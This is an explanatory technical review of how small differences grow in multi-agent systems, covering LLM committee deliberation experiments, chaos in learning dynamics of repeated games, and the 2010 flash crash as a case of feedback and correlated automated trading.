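A positive divergence index means that the distance between runs tends to grow, but not necessarily exponentially. At 0.0221 per round, the distance would take 31 rounds to double, which is longer than the whole discussion. Over the 17 rounds, exponential growth at that rate differs from a straight line between the same endpoints by at most about 2 percent. For the mixed committee without roles, where the distance grew fivefold, the difference halfway through is about a third, so careful measurements could distinguish exponential from linear growth. Shimao and colleagues estimated the index from an exponential fit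 alone.

Other kinds of growth give similar values. If the distance started at zero and rose by the same amount each round, the same fit would give an index of 0.102, above all four values for the health question. If the committees took independent random steps, the distance would grow with the square root of time and the index would be 0.051, close to the values for both committees with roles. Random drift could therefore explain those two values.

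The researchers also shuffled the order of the rounds 2,000 times and found that the index for the immigration committee with roles was far above the shuffled values. The rise over time is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but a straight-line increase would also pass this test.

The index is also noisy. For the immigration committee with roles, it was 0.040 at a temperature of 0.0001 and 0.097 at 0.01, although changing between such low temperatures should make little difference to the text. That gap is larger than most of those between committee designs on the health question.

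In a separate test, the researchers worded the immigration question in six ways, including formal, legalistic and conversational versions, and ran each version once. Another language model rated every pair of versions at least 8.5 out of 10 for similarity of meaning. Four committees chose one option and two chose another. Since committees given unchanged wording had already reached different decisions in 9 of 20 runs, a four-to-two split is about what one would expect if the wording had no effect.

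The index across the six versions was 0.030, compared with 0.084 for repeated runs of the original. Shimao and colleagues suggest that the rewordings disturbed the runs less than server noise did. However, the reworded runs had server noise too, and a Lyapunov exponent would not depend on the size of a small disturbance. A rewritten question is also a large change compared with a rounding error. Six runs, one per version, are too few to establish why the index was lower.

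The paper describes the index as an empirical measure of instability and does not claim that all such committees are chaotic. The changes in the final decision do not depend on how the distance grew. An organisation that ran the immigration committee once could have received a different decision by running it again with the same input. Controlled hardware can make a committee repeat exactly, but Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found that changing one token can still sometimes lead to a different decision.

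### The chair and the memory of earlier arguments

The chair's instructions were to summarise the different views and help the committee reach a reasoned consensus, without arguing for a particular option. In the immigration discussions, the chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, and every other role changed less than once. Shimao and colleagues then removed one role's instructions at a time but kept the agent in the committee:

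| Instructions removed | Divergence index | Runs with a decision other than the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0838 | 45% |
| Chair | 0.0304 | 0% |
| Welfare | 0.0680 | 30% |
| Rights | 0.0711 | 50% |
| Equity | 0.0413 | 25% |
| Security | 0.0822 | 45% |

Without the chair's instructions, all 20 runs reached the same decision, but the typical run did not have a majority until round 16. With the instructions, a majority usually formed in round 2. The chair therefore seems to have led the committee to an early majority whose choice varied from run to run. An agent that looks for consensus may enlarge a small lead by following it, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the index for all five questions tested, but for three the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance.

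Shortening the agents' memory also lowered the index. It fell for all four questions tested when agents saw only the last 3 arguments instead of 15, and for both questions tested when they saw only the last one. This suggests that earlier arguments help keep runs different from each other. The researchers did not measure whether shorter memory made the decisions better or worse.

### Hidden anchors

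Discussion can also pull runs back together if each agent has a fixed leaning of its own. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, call this leaning an anchor. In their model, agent i's opinion x changes from round k to round k+1 according to

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α Σⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ [bᵢ − xᵢ(k)],

where the sum runs over the agents that agent i hears. The α term pulls the agent towards their opinions, and the β term pulls it towards its anchor b, which nobody observes directly. If β is zero, this is DeGroot's averaging. If the anchor equals the agent's first opinion, it becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never entirely give up their original view.

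Suppose two agents hear each other, their anchors are 0.2 and 0.8, and α and β are equal. They settle at 0.4 and 0.6, wherever they start. In general, the final gap between them is β/(β + 2α) times the distance between their anchors. They agree completely only if their anchors are the same or β is zero. They stay far apart if their anchors are far apart and β is much larger than α.

The model also implies that two runs with the same anchors converge. If α and β are small enough to avoid overshooting and β is the same for all agents, the largest difference between the runs shrinks each round to at most 1 − β times its previous size. With β = 0.34, roughly the average in the experiments, at most about an eighth of a starting difference would remain after five rounds. The Lyapunov exponent would be negative, and a forecaster would need to know the anchors rather than the exact starting opinions.

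Pokharel and Dantu tested the model on medical diagnosis. Groups of three agents discussed ten cases for five rounds, with each agent seeing one other agent's answer. The researchers ran every case three times with each of three language models. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability the agents assigned to COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's first estimate. Neither DeGroot's rule nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows such a rise, because both keep opinions within their initial range. Llama exceeded that range by more than 0.10 in 77 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent for Qwen3-32B and 27 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

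The final opinions settled in the region between the estimated anchors in 74 percent of runs for Llama and Qwen and 60 percent for gpt-oss. These figures overstate the support for the anchor model, because the researchers estimated the anchors from the same runs. In a stricter test, they fitted the model to two runs of a case and predicted the changes in opinion in the third. The anchor model explained 44 percent of the variation for Llama, compared with about 5 percent for the simpler models. For Qwen, it did no better than the simpler models, and for gpt-oss, it did worse than predicting the average change every time.

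The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes mainly from one language model on one task, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. A good fit also doesn't rule out chaos, because the equation is linear and can't produce chaotic motion whatever values the researchers fit. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not follow pairs of runs from nearly identical starts.

### Where groups end up

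Larger groups give stronger evidence that a group's final opinions can depend more on the model than on the starting opinions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. In the Bitcoin discussions, disagreement within the group fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, closely following an exponential curve.

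DeGroot's model predicted how fast the agents would agree, but not what they would agree on. In the model, disagreement halves in ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix by magnitude. For |λ₂| = 0.8, this is about three rounds. The model predicted the correct outcome among "for", "neutral" and "against" in 32 percent of cases, no better than guessing. Groups that began with a large majority in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while discussions of veganism tended to end in favour.

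Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found a similar drift in eight smaller models by measuring how an agent's confidence in a statement changes after it hears another agent's view. In groups of 12, the gap between the most and least confident agents widened in 5.9 to 25.6 percent of rounds, depending on the model, which cannot happen if agents average their views. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate much larger groups and changed only the style of the messages, for example from neutral to assertive. For one model, the change in style moved the group's final confidence by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The style affected every exchange, so small shifts could add up over 30 rounds without exponential growth.

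Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested whether a group's initial estimates affect its final ones. Agents started with different estimates of a numerical fact, such as the share of the Earth's surface that water covers, and then discussed it. Yang fitted a line relating the group's final average to its initial one. A slope of 0 means the starting difference disappeared, and a slope of 1 means it remained in full. On the water question, the slope was 0.00 for Qwen, 0.07 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose groups moved towards 71 percent from both sides. It was 1.01 for DeepSeek and Gemini, whose groups averaged their estimates. Large starting differences therefore shrank or stayed about the same. Yang did not compare nearly identical starts, so the test could have missed sensitivity to small differences.

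Whether a group agrees also depends on how its members communicate. When shown a single neighbour's number, DeepSeek moved furthest towards it of the five models, and Claude moved least. But when six agents argued in ordinary text, agents in Claude groups and in GPT-5.5 groups converged to within about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while those in DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen groups stayed 59 to 76 points apart. Predicting agreement from the reaction to one neighbour would therefore have ranked the groups in the wrong order. Measuring how an agent reacts to a whole group's arguments gave much better predictions across 16 models.

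### Agreement, division and mixed groups

Agents sometimes converge without influencing one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents answered a questionnaire about subsidies for electric cars after each of 20 rounds. Some groups discussed the issue, and others only answered the questionnaire. With Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation of opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so the agents did not need discussion to converge. With GPT-4.1, the standard deviation rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it.

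The result changed when the researchers gave the agents firm opposing positions. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. With discussion, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps, but 40 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides. No group that started neutral split into camps. Yang likewise found that none of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion. When Yang started two communities with opposing views, the gap between them shrank, but it stayed about the same when Yang instructed agents to favour views like their own. In these experiments, lasting division came from assigned positions, a preference for similar views, or models that gave little weight to other agents' arguments.

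Agents that agree may have adopted one another's answers instead of reaching the same conclusion independently. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents first reconsidered their answers alone. In 29 percent of the cases where an agent kept its answer at that stage, it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' positions without their reasons. Batra, Thukral and colleagues found in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) that debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than private reflection did. A unanimous vote in one run is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same vote.

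Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which have the same leanings. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics in pairs. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a style and stance typical of that model, whatever the topic. Pairs of different models usually ended somewhere between the styles and stances typical of each.

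*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that mixing models can weaken a shared bias. But a shared bias can also make a group easier to forecast, because it pulls every run towards the same result. A weaker shared bias may be one reason why the mixed committee without roles had the highest divergence index on the health question, though Shimao and colleagues did not test this. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can also strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, and that these effects do not change in proportion to the number of agents. A forecast based on a group of five may therefore fail for a group of fifty, even with the same model and question.

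## Agents that learn against each other in repeated games

Chaos among interacting agents is best understood for simple learning programs that play the same game repeatedly and adjust after every round. Mathematicians have proved that small differences grow exponentially for some of these learners. The language models in the committees did not learn in this sense, because their networks stayed fixed while the transcript grew.

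### Matching pennies and the multiplicative-weights update

In matching pennies, two players called Row and Column each show heads or tails on a coin. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses one to Column if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and can react to earlier ones.

In matching pennies, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ, so a player who always shows the same side is easy to beat. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting cycle. If Row expects heads, Row shows heads. Column then does best with tails, so Row switches to tails, and so on. The players can escape the cycle only with mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. If both show heads half the time,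 neither can do better by changing alone. This combination is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The multiplicative-weights update is a standard rule for learning in repeated games. Each player keeps a score for every action, equal to the total points the player would have earned by choosing that action in every round so far. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ε × score), where the step size ε sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. A language model picks tokens by the same formula, with 1/temperature in place of ε.

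Let x be Row's probability of heads and y Column's. Heads earns Row 2y − 1 points on average, and tails earns 1 − 2y. For Column, heads earns 1 − 2x and tails 2x − 1. The players add these averages to their scores regardless of how the coins land, so the rule is deterministic.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the players start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5. In round 1, both of Row's actions earn 0, so x stays at 0.6. Column would lose 0.2 points with heads and win 0.2 with tails. This multiplies the ratio of Column's heads probability to its tails probability by e^(−0.5 × 0.4), or 0.82, so y falls to 0.45. In round 2, heads earns Row −0.1 and tails earns +0.1, so x falls to 0.576, and y falls again.

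| Round | Row's chance of heads | Column's chance of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.137 |

The players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it.

### Why small differences expand

The drift occurs because each player reacts to the other's previous position. Let a be Row's lead in score for heads over tails, multiplied by ε, and let b be the same for Column. Near the equilibrium, one round adds εb to a and subtracts εa from b. The point (a, b) therefore moves at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium, by ε times the length of that line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new distance from the equilibrium is √(1 + ε²) times the old one. For ε = 0.5, this factor is 1.118, which matches the first step in the table.

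Near the equilibrium, the gap between two nearby runs grows by a factor of √(1 + ε²) per round, so the area of a small square of starting points grows by a factor of 1 + ε². Farther away, the area grows by a factor of 1 + 16ε²x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This factor stays above 1 but gets very close to 1 when either player almost always shows the same side.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that such expansion occurs in every two-player zero-sum game, except trivial ones in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. They treated the accumulated scores as the state and calculated how one round changes the volume of a small set of states. If the step size is small enough and every action's probability stays at or above some minimum, the volume grows by at least a fixed percentage per round. A set of volume V in d dimensions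 must contain points at least V^(1/d)/2 apart, so when the volume grows exponentially, the distance between some pairs of runs must also grow exponentially.

Cheung and Tao (2020) formally define "Lyapunov chaotic" in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*. Every neighbourhood of any starting state, however small its radius δ, must contain another state that moves at least a constant times δe^(γt) away within t rounds, where γ is positive. The condition applies only while the whole neighbourhood stays inside a given region.

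The gap between two runs can grow slowly. In matching pennies with ε = 0.1, the gap near the equilibrium doubles about every 139 rounds. With ε = 0.01, it doubles about every 14,000 rounds, because the doubling time is proportional to 1/ε².

Exponential growth of this kind is weaker than chaos as defined earlier, which also requires bounded motion that never repeats. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the gap between two runs grows at the same rate as their distance from the equilibrium, much as the gap between two savings accounts grows with the balances. Because a score changes by a limited amount per round, the set of possible scores can't keep expanding exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras used this limit to prove that any small neighbourhood contains starting points whose runs eventually reach a state in which a player hardly ever uses one of the actions.

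Away from the equilibrium, the runs separate in a less orderly way. In a simulation by Cheung and Piliouras, a small square of starting points grew longer and thinner as it circled the equilibrium for 1,800 rounds. According to Cheung and Tao, earlier work showed that play in zero-sum games never returns very close to an earlier state and eventually fluctuates irregularly near the edge of the strategy space, where some probabilities are almost zero.

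When players show one side of the coin almost every time, large differences in their scores for heads and tails may barely affect what they do next, but they affect when the players will switch sides. If Row's score for heads is 20 points higher than its score for tails, Column can erase that lead in about ten rounds by always showing tails. A 40-point lead takes twice as long. Until the smaller lead is nearly gone, Row shows heads almost every time in both cases, so a forecaster who sees only the coins can't tell them apart.

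The expansion does not depend on the details of the learning rule. Cheung and Piliouras extended the proof to a wider family of rules, to players who use different rules or step sizes, and to networks of many players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours.

### Games with partly shared interests

Most real interactions are not zero-sum. Cheung and Tao split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a coordination part, in which both players receive the same payoff. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, the zero-sum part is (A − B)/2 and the coordination part is (A + B)/2. The zero-sum part expands the volume of a small set of scores, while the coordination part shrinks it. For small steps, the two effects add up.

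Suppose Row now plays matching pennies for 1.25 points and Column for 0.75. The game is then ordinary matching pennies plus a coordination game a quarter as large. The coordination game's shrinking effect grows with the square of its payoffs, so the expansion falls to 1 − (1/4)², or about 94 percent, of what it was. Cheung and Tao proved that the learners are Lyapunov chaotic whenever the zero-sum part dominates in a precise sense. Slightly changing the payoffs of a typical game in this class leaves it in the class, so such games are not rare exceptions.

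Whether learning is chaotic depends on the learning rule as well as the game, and a small change to the rule reverses the result. The "optimistic" version of the update counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, so each player expects the recent trend to continue. This rule converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Cheung and Piliouras showed that it is Lyapunov chaotic in coordination games.

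Large learning steps can cause chaos even in games where slow learning always converges. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) studies a large population choosing between two options that each get worse as more people choose them, such as two roads. Suppose the travel time on each road equals its share of drivers, 60 percent of drivers start on the first road, and all drivers learn by multiplicative weights with a step size of 10. The first road's share falls to 17 percent in the next round and then jumps to 99 percent, because everyone reacts to the same information at once.

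If crowding affects both roads equally, the shares eventually swing back and forth regularly. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that if it affects them unequally, a large enough step produces Li–Yorke chaos. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points where runs from any two of them come arbitrarily close and move apart again infinitely often. A model of biological evolution that nearly matches this rule for small steps converged at every step size.

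### Random games with many actions and players

Slow learning can also be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied rock-paper-scissors with a small reward or penalty for ties. Cheung and Piliouras report that the study's simulations showed chaos in zero-sum versions of the game, even though the players adjusted continuously instead of in steps. Continuous learning of this kind preserves the volume of a set of states in zero-sum games, but the set can still stretch in one direction and shrink equally in another. Expanding volume is therefore sufficient for sensitive dependence but not necessary.

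Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, investigated how common chaos is by generating games at random. Each of two players had 50 possible moves, so the state consisted of 98 independent probabilities. The players chose moves by the exponential formula, but old payoffs gradually lost their influence:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + latest payoff.

For example, a payoff loses half its weight every 69 rounds when α = 0.01 and keeps its full weight when α = 0. A second parameter, Γ, set the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 for a zero-sum game to 0 for unrelated payoffs.

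In some games the probabilities settled down, in others they repeated in a cycle, and in many they followed a chaotic attractor. Learning was most stable when the players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum, and least stable when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. These attractors are bounded, unlike the spiral in matching pennies, and Galla and Farmer measured their Lyapunov exponents directly. In the most complex example, some moves had a probability as low as 10^-72 for long periods and then suddenly became likely. The total payoff also went through calm periods and bursts, which Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets.

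The attractors with the most dimensions appeared at a correlation of about −0.6 and with almost perfect memory, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. On a low-dimensional attractor, the players soon return to a situation much like an earlier one, so a forecaster who doesn't know the rule can look up what happened last time. A close match may not turn up in any realistic amount of data if the attractor has many dimensions. Galla and Farmer conjecture, but did not prove, that some games are therefore impossible to learn by any method based on past play.

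In some experiments, people's estimated memory and sensitivity to payoffs were near or inside the chaotic range. Most of these experiments used games with few moves, so they do not show that people behave chaotically in complicated games.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to any number of players p. Stability depends on the ratio α/β, where β plays the role of the step size ε. A high ratio means that the players forget quickly or react weakly to their scores. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, all runs converge to a single equilibrium only if

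α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718 and the payoffs are scaled to a standard size. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. If the ratio is 5, for example, ten players settle down and eleven do not. At any fixed ratio, adding enough players eventually destroys the stable equilibrium, so the stable region shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

In a random zero-sum game with two players, many moves and gradual learning, any forgetting is enough for play to settle. This no longer holds with three or more players, where chaos occurs over a range of memory lengths.

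The formula gives the point where the single equilibrium becomes unstable, but instability alone does not show that the motion beyond that point is chaotic. Sanders and colleagues say that Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most of these cases, but they did not publish the values. Their simulations were small because the payoff table grows so fast with the number of players and moves. Ten players with ten moves each would need a table of 100 billion numbers, and the largest group they simulated had five players with four moves each. When payoffs were positively correlated, the runs usually settled at one of several equilibria, so a forecaster would need to know which one the starting state leads to.

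### Averages that settle while play does not

In a zero-sum game, the average of each player's strategy over time can approach equilibrium even if the strategies themselves never settle. Matching pennies shows why. Row's lead in score for heads over tails changes by 4y − 2 each round. After n rounds, the total change in the lead is 4n times the difference between Column's average chance of heads and one half. Rearranging gives

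Column's average = 1/2 + (change in Row's lead)/(4n).

If the lead has changed by 200 points after 10,000 rounds, Column's average is 0.505, although Column may have spent long periods close to 0 and close to 1. The average approaches one half whenever the lead grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Learning theorists have proved a general version of this result. With a constant step size, the averages in a zero-sum game come close to equilibrium, and choosing a small step keeps the remaining error small. If the steps shrink as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, the error disappears in the long run. Cheung and Piliouras proved that even with these shrinking steps, play in individual rounds can still leave the neighbourhood of equilibrium.

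Whether the average is useful depends on what the forecaster needs to know. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose average position is moderate while their actual positions swing between extremes. A correct forecast of the average would not show where the parties stand in a given year, which is what matters to voters.

The guarantee is also weaker outside zero-sum games. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos explain that the long-run frequencies then approach a much larger set of outcomes, called coarse correlated equilibria. Some of these outcomes are clearly irrational. Players can pass the usual test of successful learning, which compares their total payoff with that of the best single action, even if they always choose actions that are worse than another available action no matter what the other players do.

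### Exploration and sparse networks

Players can also settle into stable behavior if they keep trying actions that look inferior, which researchers call exploration. In Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, each player keeps a running average of the payoff from each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(average/T). A higher exploration rate T makes the choices more random, as a higher temperature does in a language model.

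Exploration and forgetting are two descriptions of the same effect here. If Galla and Farmer's scores are rescaled into running averages, their ratio α/β becomes T. In matching pennies, forgetting changes the growth factor near the equilibrium from √(1 + ε²) to √((1 − α)² + ε²). With ε = 0.1, forgetting slightly more than 0.5% of the score each round brings this factor below 1, so play spirals inward instead of outward.

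Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, worked out how much exploration guarantees convergence when each player plays two-player games only with neighbours in a network. In the limit of small learning steps, all runs converge to the same equilibrium if every player's exploration rate exceeds

½ × σ × (largest number of neighbours).

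σ measures how far the players' interests coincide in any one of these games. If every game is zero-sum, σ is zero and any positive exploration rate is enough, however many players there are. In the version of matching pennies with stakes of 1.25 and 0.75 points, σ is 1. If players in a ring each play this game with their two neighbours, a rate above 1 is enough for ten players or ten thousand. If 101 players all play each other, the guarantee requires a rate above 50, at which they choose almost at random. Lower rates may also work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

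In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to random networks, in which each pair of players is connected with a fixed probability. They simulated a form of rock-paper-scissors, among other games. With a connection probability of 5 percent, more than 150 players converged at exploration rates below 2, but at 75 percent, convergence could fail with only 25 players. Each player has about 7 neighbours in the first network and 18 in the second, so the number of neighbours mattered more than the number of players.

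Leonte and colleagues present this as an answer to Sanders and colleagues, who assumed that every player's payoff depends on everyone else's actions. Both results can hold because they describe different situations. A designer can limit how many robots in a swarm communicate with each other, while traders who all respond to one market price are closer to a fully connected group.

When exploration stabilizes learning, the players settle at a quantal response equilibrium, in which they still choose worse actions some of the time. This equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium if the exploration rate T is large. Pangallo and colleagues likewise found that players who forget quickly or hardly react to payoffs converge to nearly random choices. Hussain and colleagues propose a central procedure that adjusts the exploration rates so that learning stays stable while the players approach a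 Nash equilibrium.

### From simple learners to neural networks

The theorems describe players with a few scores, but modern reinforcement learning adjusts the many weights of a neural network using random samples. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) reports Lyapunov exponents measured for such networks during training. Pairs of agents learned matching pennies and three other two-action games, and three agents learned to spread out over a set of landmarks. Each test used eight random seeds.

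The largest exponent was close to zero in every task except matching pennies, where it was 0.039 ± 0.002. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the matching pennies result as cycling, although a positive exponent normally indicates chaos. Their method can't easily distinguish cycling from chaos. It searches the record of a training run for moments when the agents were in similar states, then measures how quickly the later states diverge. Random draws during training also make them diverge, so noise could produce a positive exponent without any sensitivity to the starting state. Comparing two training runs with identical random draws and slightly different starting weights would be a better test.

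More exploration did not always make learning more stable in this study. The agents in the matching pennies test sometimes chose an action completely at random. When the researchers reduced the rate of random actions to zero by the end of training, the agents settled at a fixed point. A small remaining rate produced cycles, and higher rates made the cycles smaller or less regular. The theorems on Q-learning leave out the noise of individual draws and cover a different kind of exploration, in which better actions are always more likely than worse ones.

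None of these studies tested language-model agents, and the theorems do not apply to them directly. A multiplicative-weights player updates a score for every action after every round, while a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights until its developer retrains it. Until then, the agent adapts only through its context and saved notes. It also sees its opponents' actions but not the probabilities behind them, and the payoffs may change from day to day.

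An agent's notes could still work somewhat like scores. Suppose two companies use language-model agents to set prices, and each agent records how much it sold at each price and what the competitor charged. If the agents keep these records for a long time and react strongly to small differences in them, they resemble Galla and Farmer's players with long memories. A researcher could test this by changing one entry in the notes and measuring how much the probability of each price changes, then repeating with older entries. This would give rough equivalents of β and α, though a language model might react to a note's wording as much as to its numbers.

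Retraining is more like a single large step. If several developers retrain their agents on records of the same market, the agents may all react at once to conditions that their reactions then change, like the drivers on the two roads. The results on congestion games suggest that smaller or less synchronised updates would reduce this risk. But the equations leave out developers' decisions about what to train on and whether to release the result.

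## Markets and simulated societies of many agents

Financial markets were among the first places where many automated agents reacted to one another at high speed with real money. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US stock indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trading programs involved were much simpler than language models, but regulators later reconstructed their actions almost second by second.

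### The flash crash of 2010

Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US agencies that regulate shares and futures, wrote the account. According to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about European government debt that afternoon. The volume of standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since the morning.

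At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

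Many of the first buyers were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300, and they began selling too. Their trading made up a third of the market's volume, and the fund's program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
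| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-Mini falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The same firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
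| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |

The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. The fund's selling therefore can't explain the fall by itself. The price also depended on how many other traders were willing to buy, and more were willing after the pause.

### Feedback or chaos

Donald Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), reads the regulators' account as a case of positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Let a(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and B the volume the market would have without it. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to trade k more among themselves. Then

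a(t+1) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k) a(t)].

If k is 4, each contract sold adds 0.45 contracts to the program's sales in the next minute, and the program's selling levels off at about 16 percent of B. If k is above about 10, each contract sold adds more than one, and sales grow exponentially until the order runs out. Rapid trading among the high-frequency firms could thus make an otherwise harmless selling rule dangerous.

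This runaway growth is not chaos. If k is 19, the gap between two runs grows by 80 percent a minute, but sales grow at least as fast, as the balances did in the example of the two savings accounts. A forecaster who knew k and B could predict the whole episode.

Positive feedback can also provide the stretching in a chaotic system. In a market, limits on the firms' holdings and the return of buyers at low prices might provide the folding. The regulators' account establishes that there was feedback, but it describes only one run, which isn't enough to tell whether the market was also chaotic.

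Researchers could test for chaos in a simulated market by rerunning the afternoon of a crash with one small order removed. If feedback alone caused the crash, it would come at nearly the same minute and reach nearly the same depth. If the market was close to a tipping point, removing the order might determine whether it crashed, but two runs that both crashed would still look alike. In a chaotic market, the two price paths would keep moving apart at a similar rate for a range of order sizes, and later price swings would come at different times. The reliability of the result would depend on how realistically the simulated traders behaved.

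Real trading records offer few comparisons. In the 12 months before the crash, only two single-day sales in the E-Mini had been as large as the fund's. The cause remains in dispute because nobody can repeat the afternoon without a particular order. The US government later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel, while other analysts consider the fund's sale a much better explanation.

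### Five forms of instability

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list feedback loops and chaos separately. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation describes three ways in which groups of agents fail: they may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude when they should compete. It then gives seven risk factors that make such failures more likely. One is "destabilising dynamics", which arise when systems adapt in response to one another. It takes five forms, and each poses a different problem for a forecaster:

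| Form | What happens | What a forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A change causes more change in the same direction | How strong the loop is and what stops it |
| Cyclic behaviour | The agents repeat a sequence of actions | Where they are in the cycle |
| Chaos | Small differences between runs keep growing | The present state, to a precision that rises exponentially with the length of the forecast |
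| Phase transition | The group's behaviour changes abruptly when some condition crosses a threshold | How close the group is to the threshold |
| Distributional shift | The agents meet situations unlike those they were trained on | How they behave in the new situations |

Chaos limits even a forecaster who knows the rules exactly. The other four forms can ruin a forecast just as thoroughly, but better knowledge of the agents or their situation can often repair it. A group can also show several forms at once. Learning players in congestion games, for example, can go from stable to cyclic to chaotic behavior as their learning steps get larger.

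### When many organisations make the same decision

Agents in different organisations can act alike, and fail at the same time, without influencing one another, because they run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures under another risk factor, network effects.

Suppose 100 firms use agents to decide whether to sell shares after an ambiguous news story, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of selling. If the decisions are independent, an average of 10 firms sell, with a standard deviation of 3. If all the agents use the same model and interpret the story the same way, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody sells and a 10 percent chance that everyone does. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between each pair of firms raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10.

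The risk in this example does not come from chaos, because no small difference grows. A forecaster might even find the shared model easier to predict than 100 different ones, by giving it the story and seeing what it does. But if its answer varies between attempts, the forecaster also needs to know whether it would vary in the same way at every firm.

Correlated decisions also contributed to the flash crash. By about 2:45 p.m., as the E-Mini was starting to recover, many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares had stopped trading. Their systems had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, which was a sensible precaution for each firm. According to MarketWatch, regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholders, which firms post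 far from the market price because they are required to quote one. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

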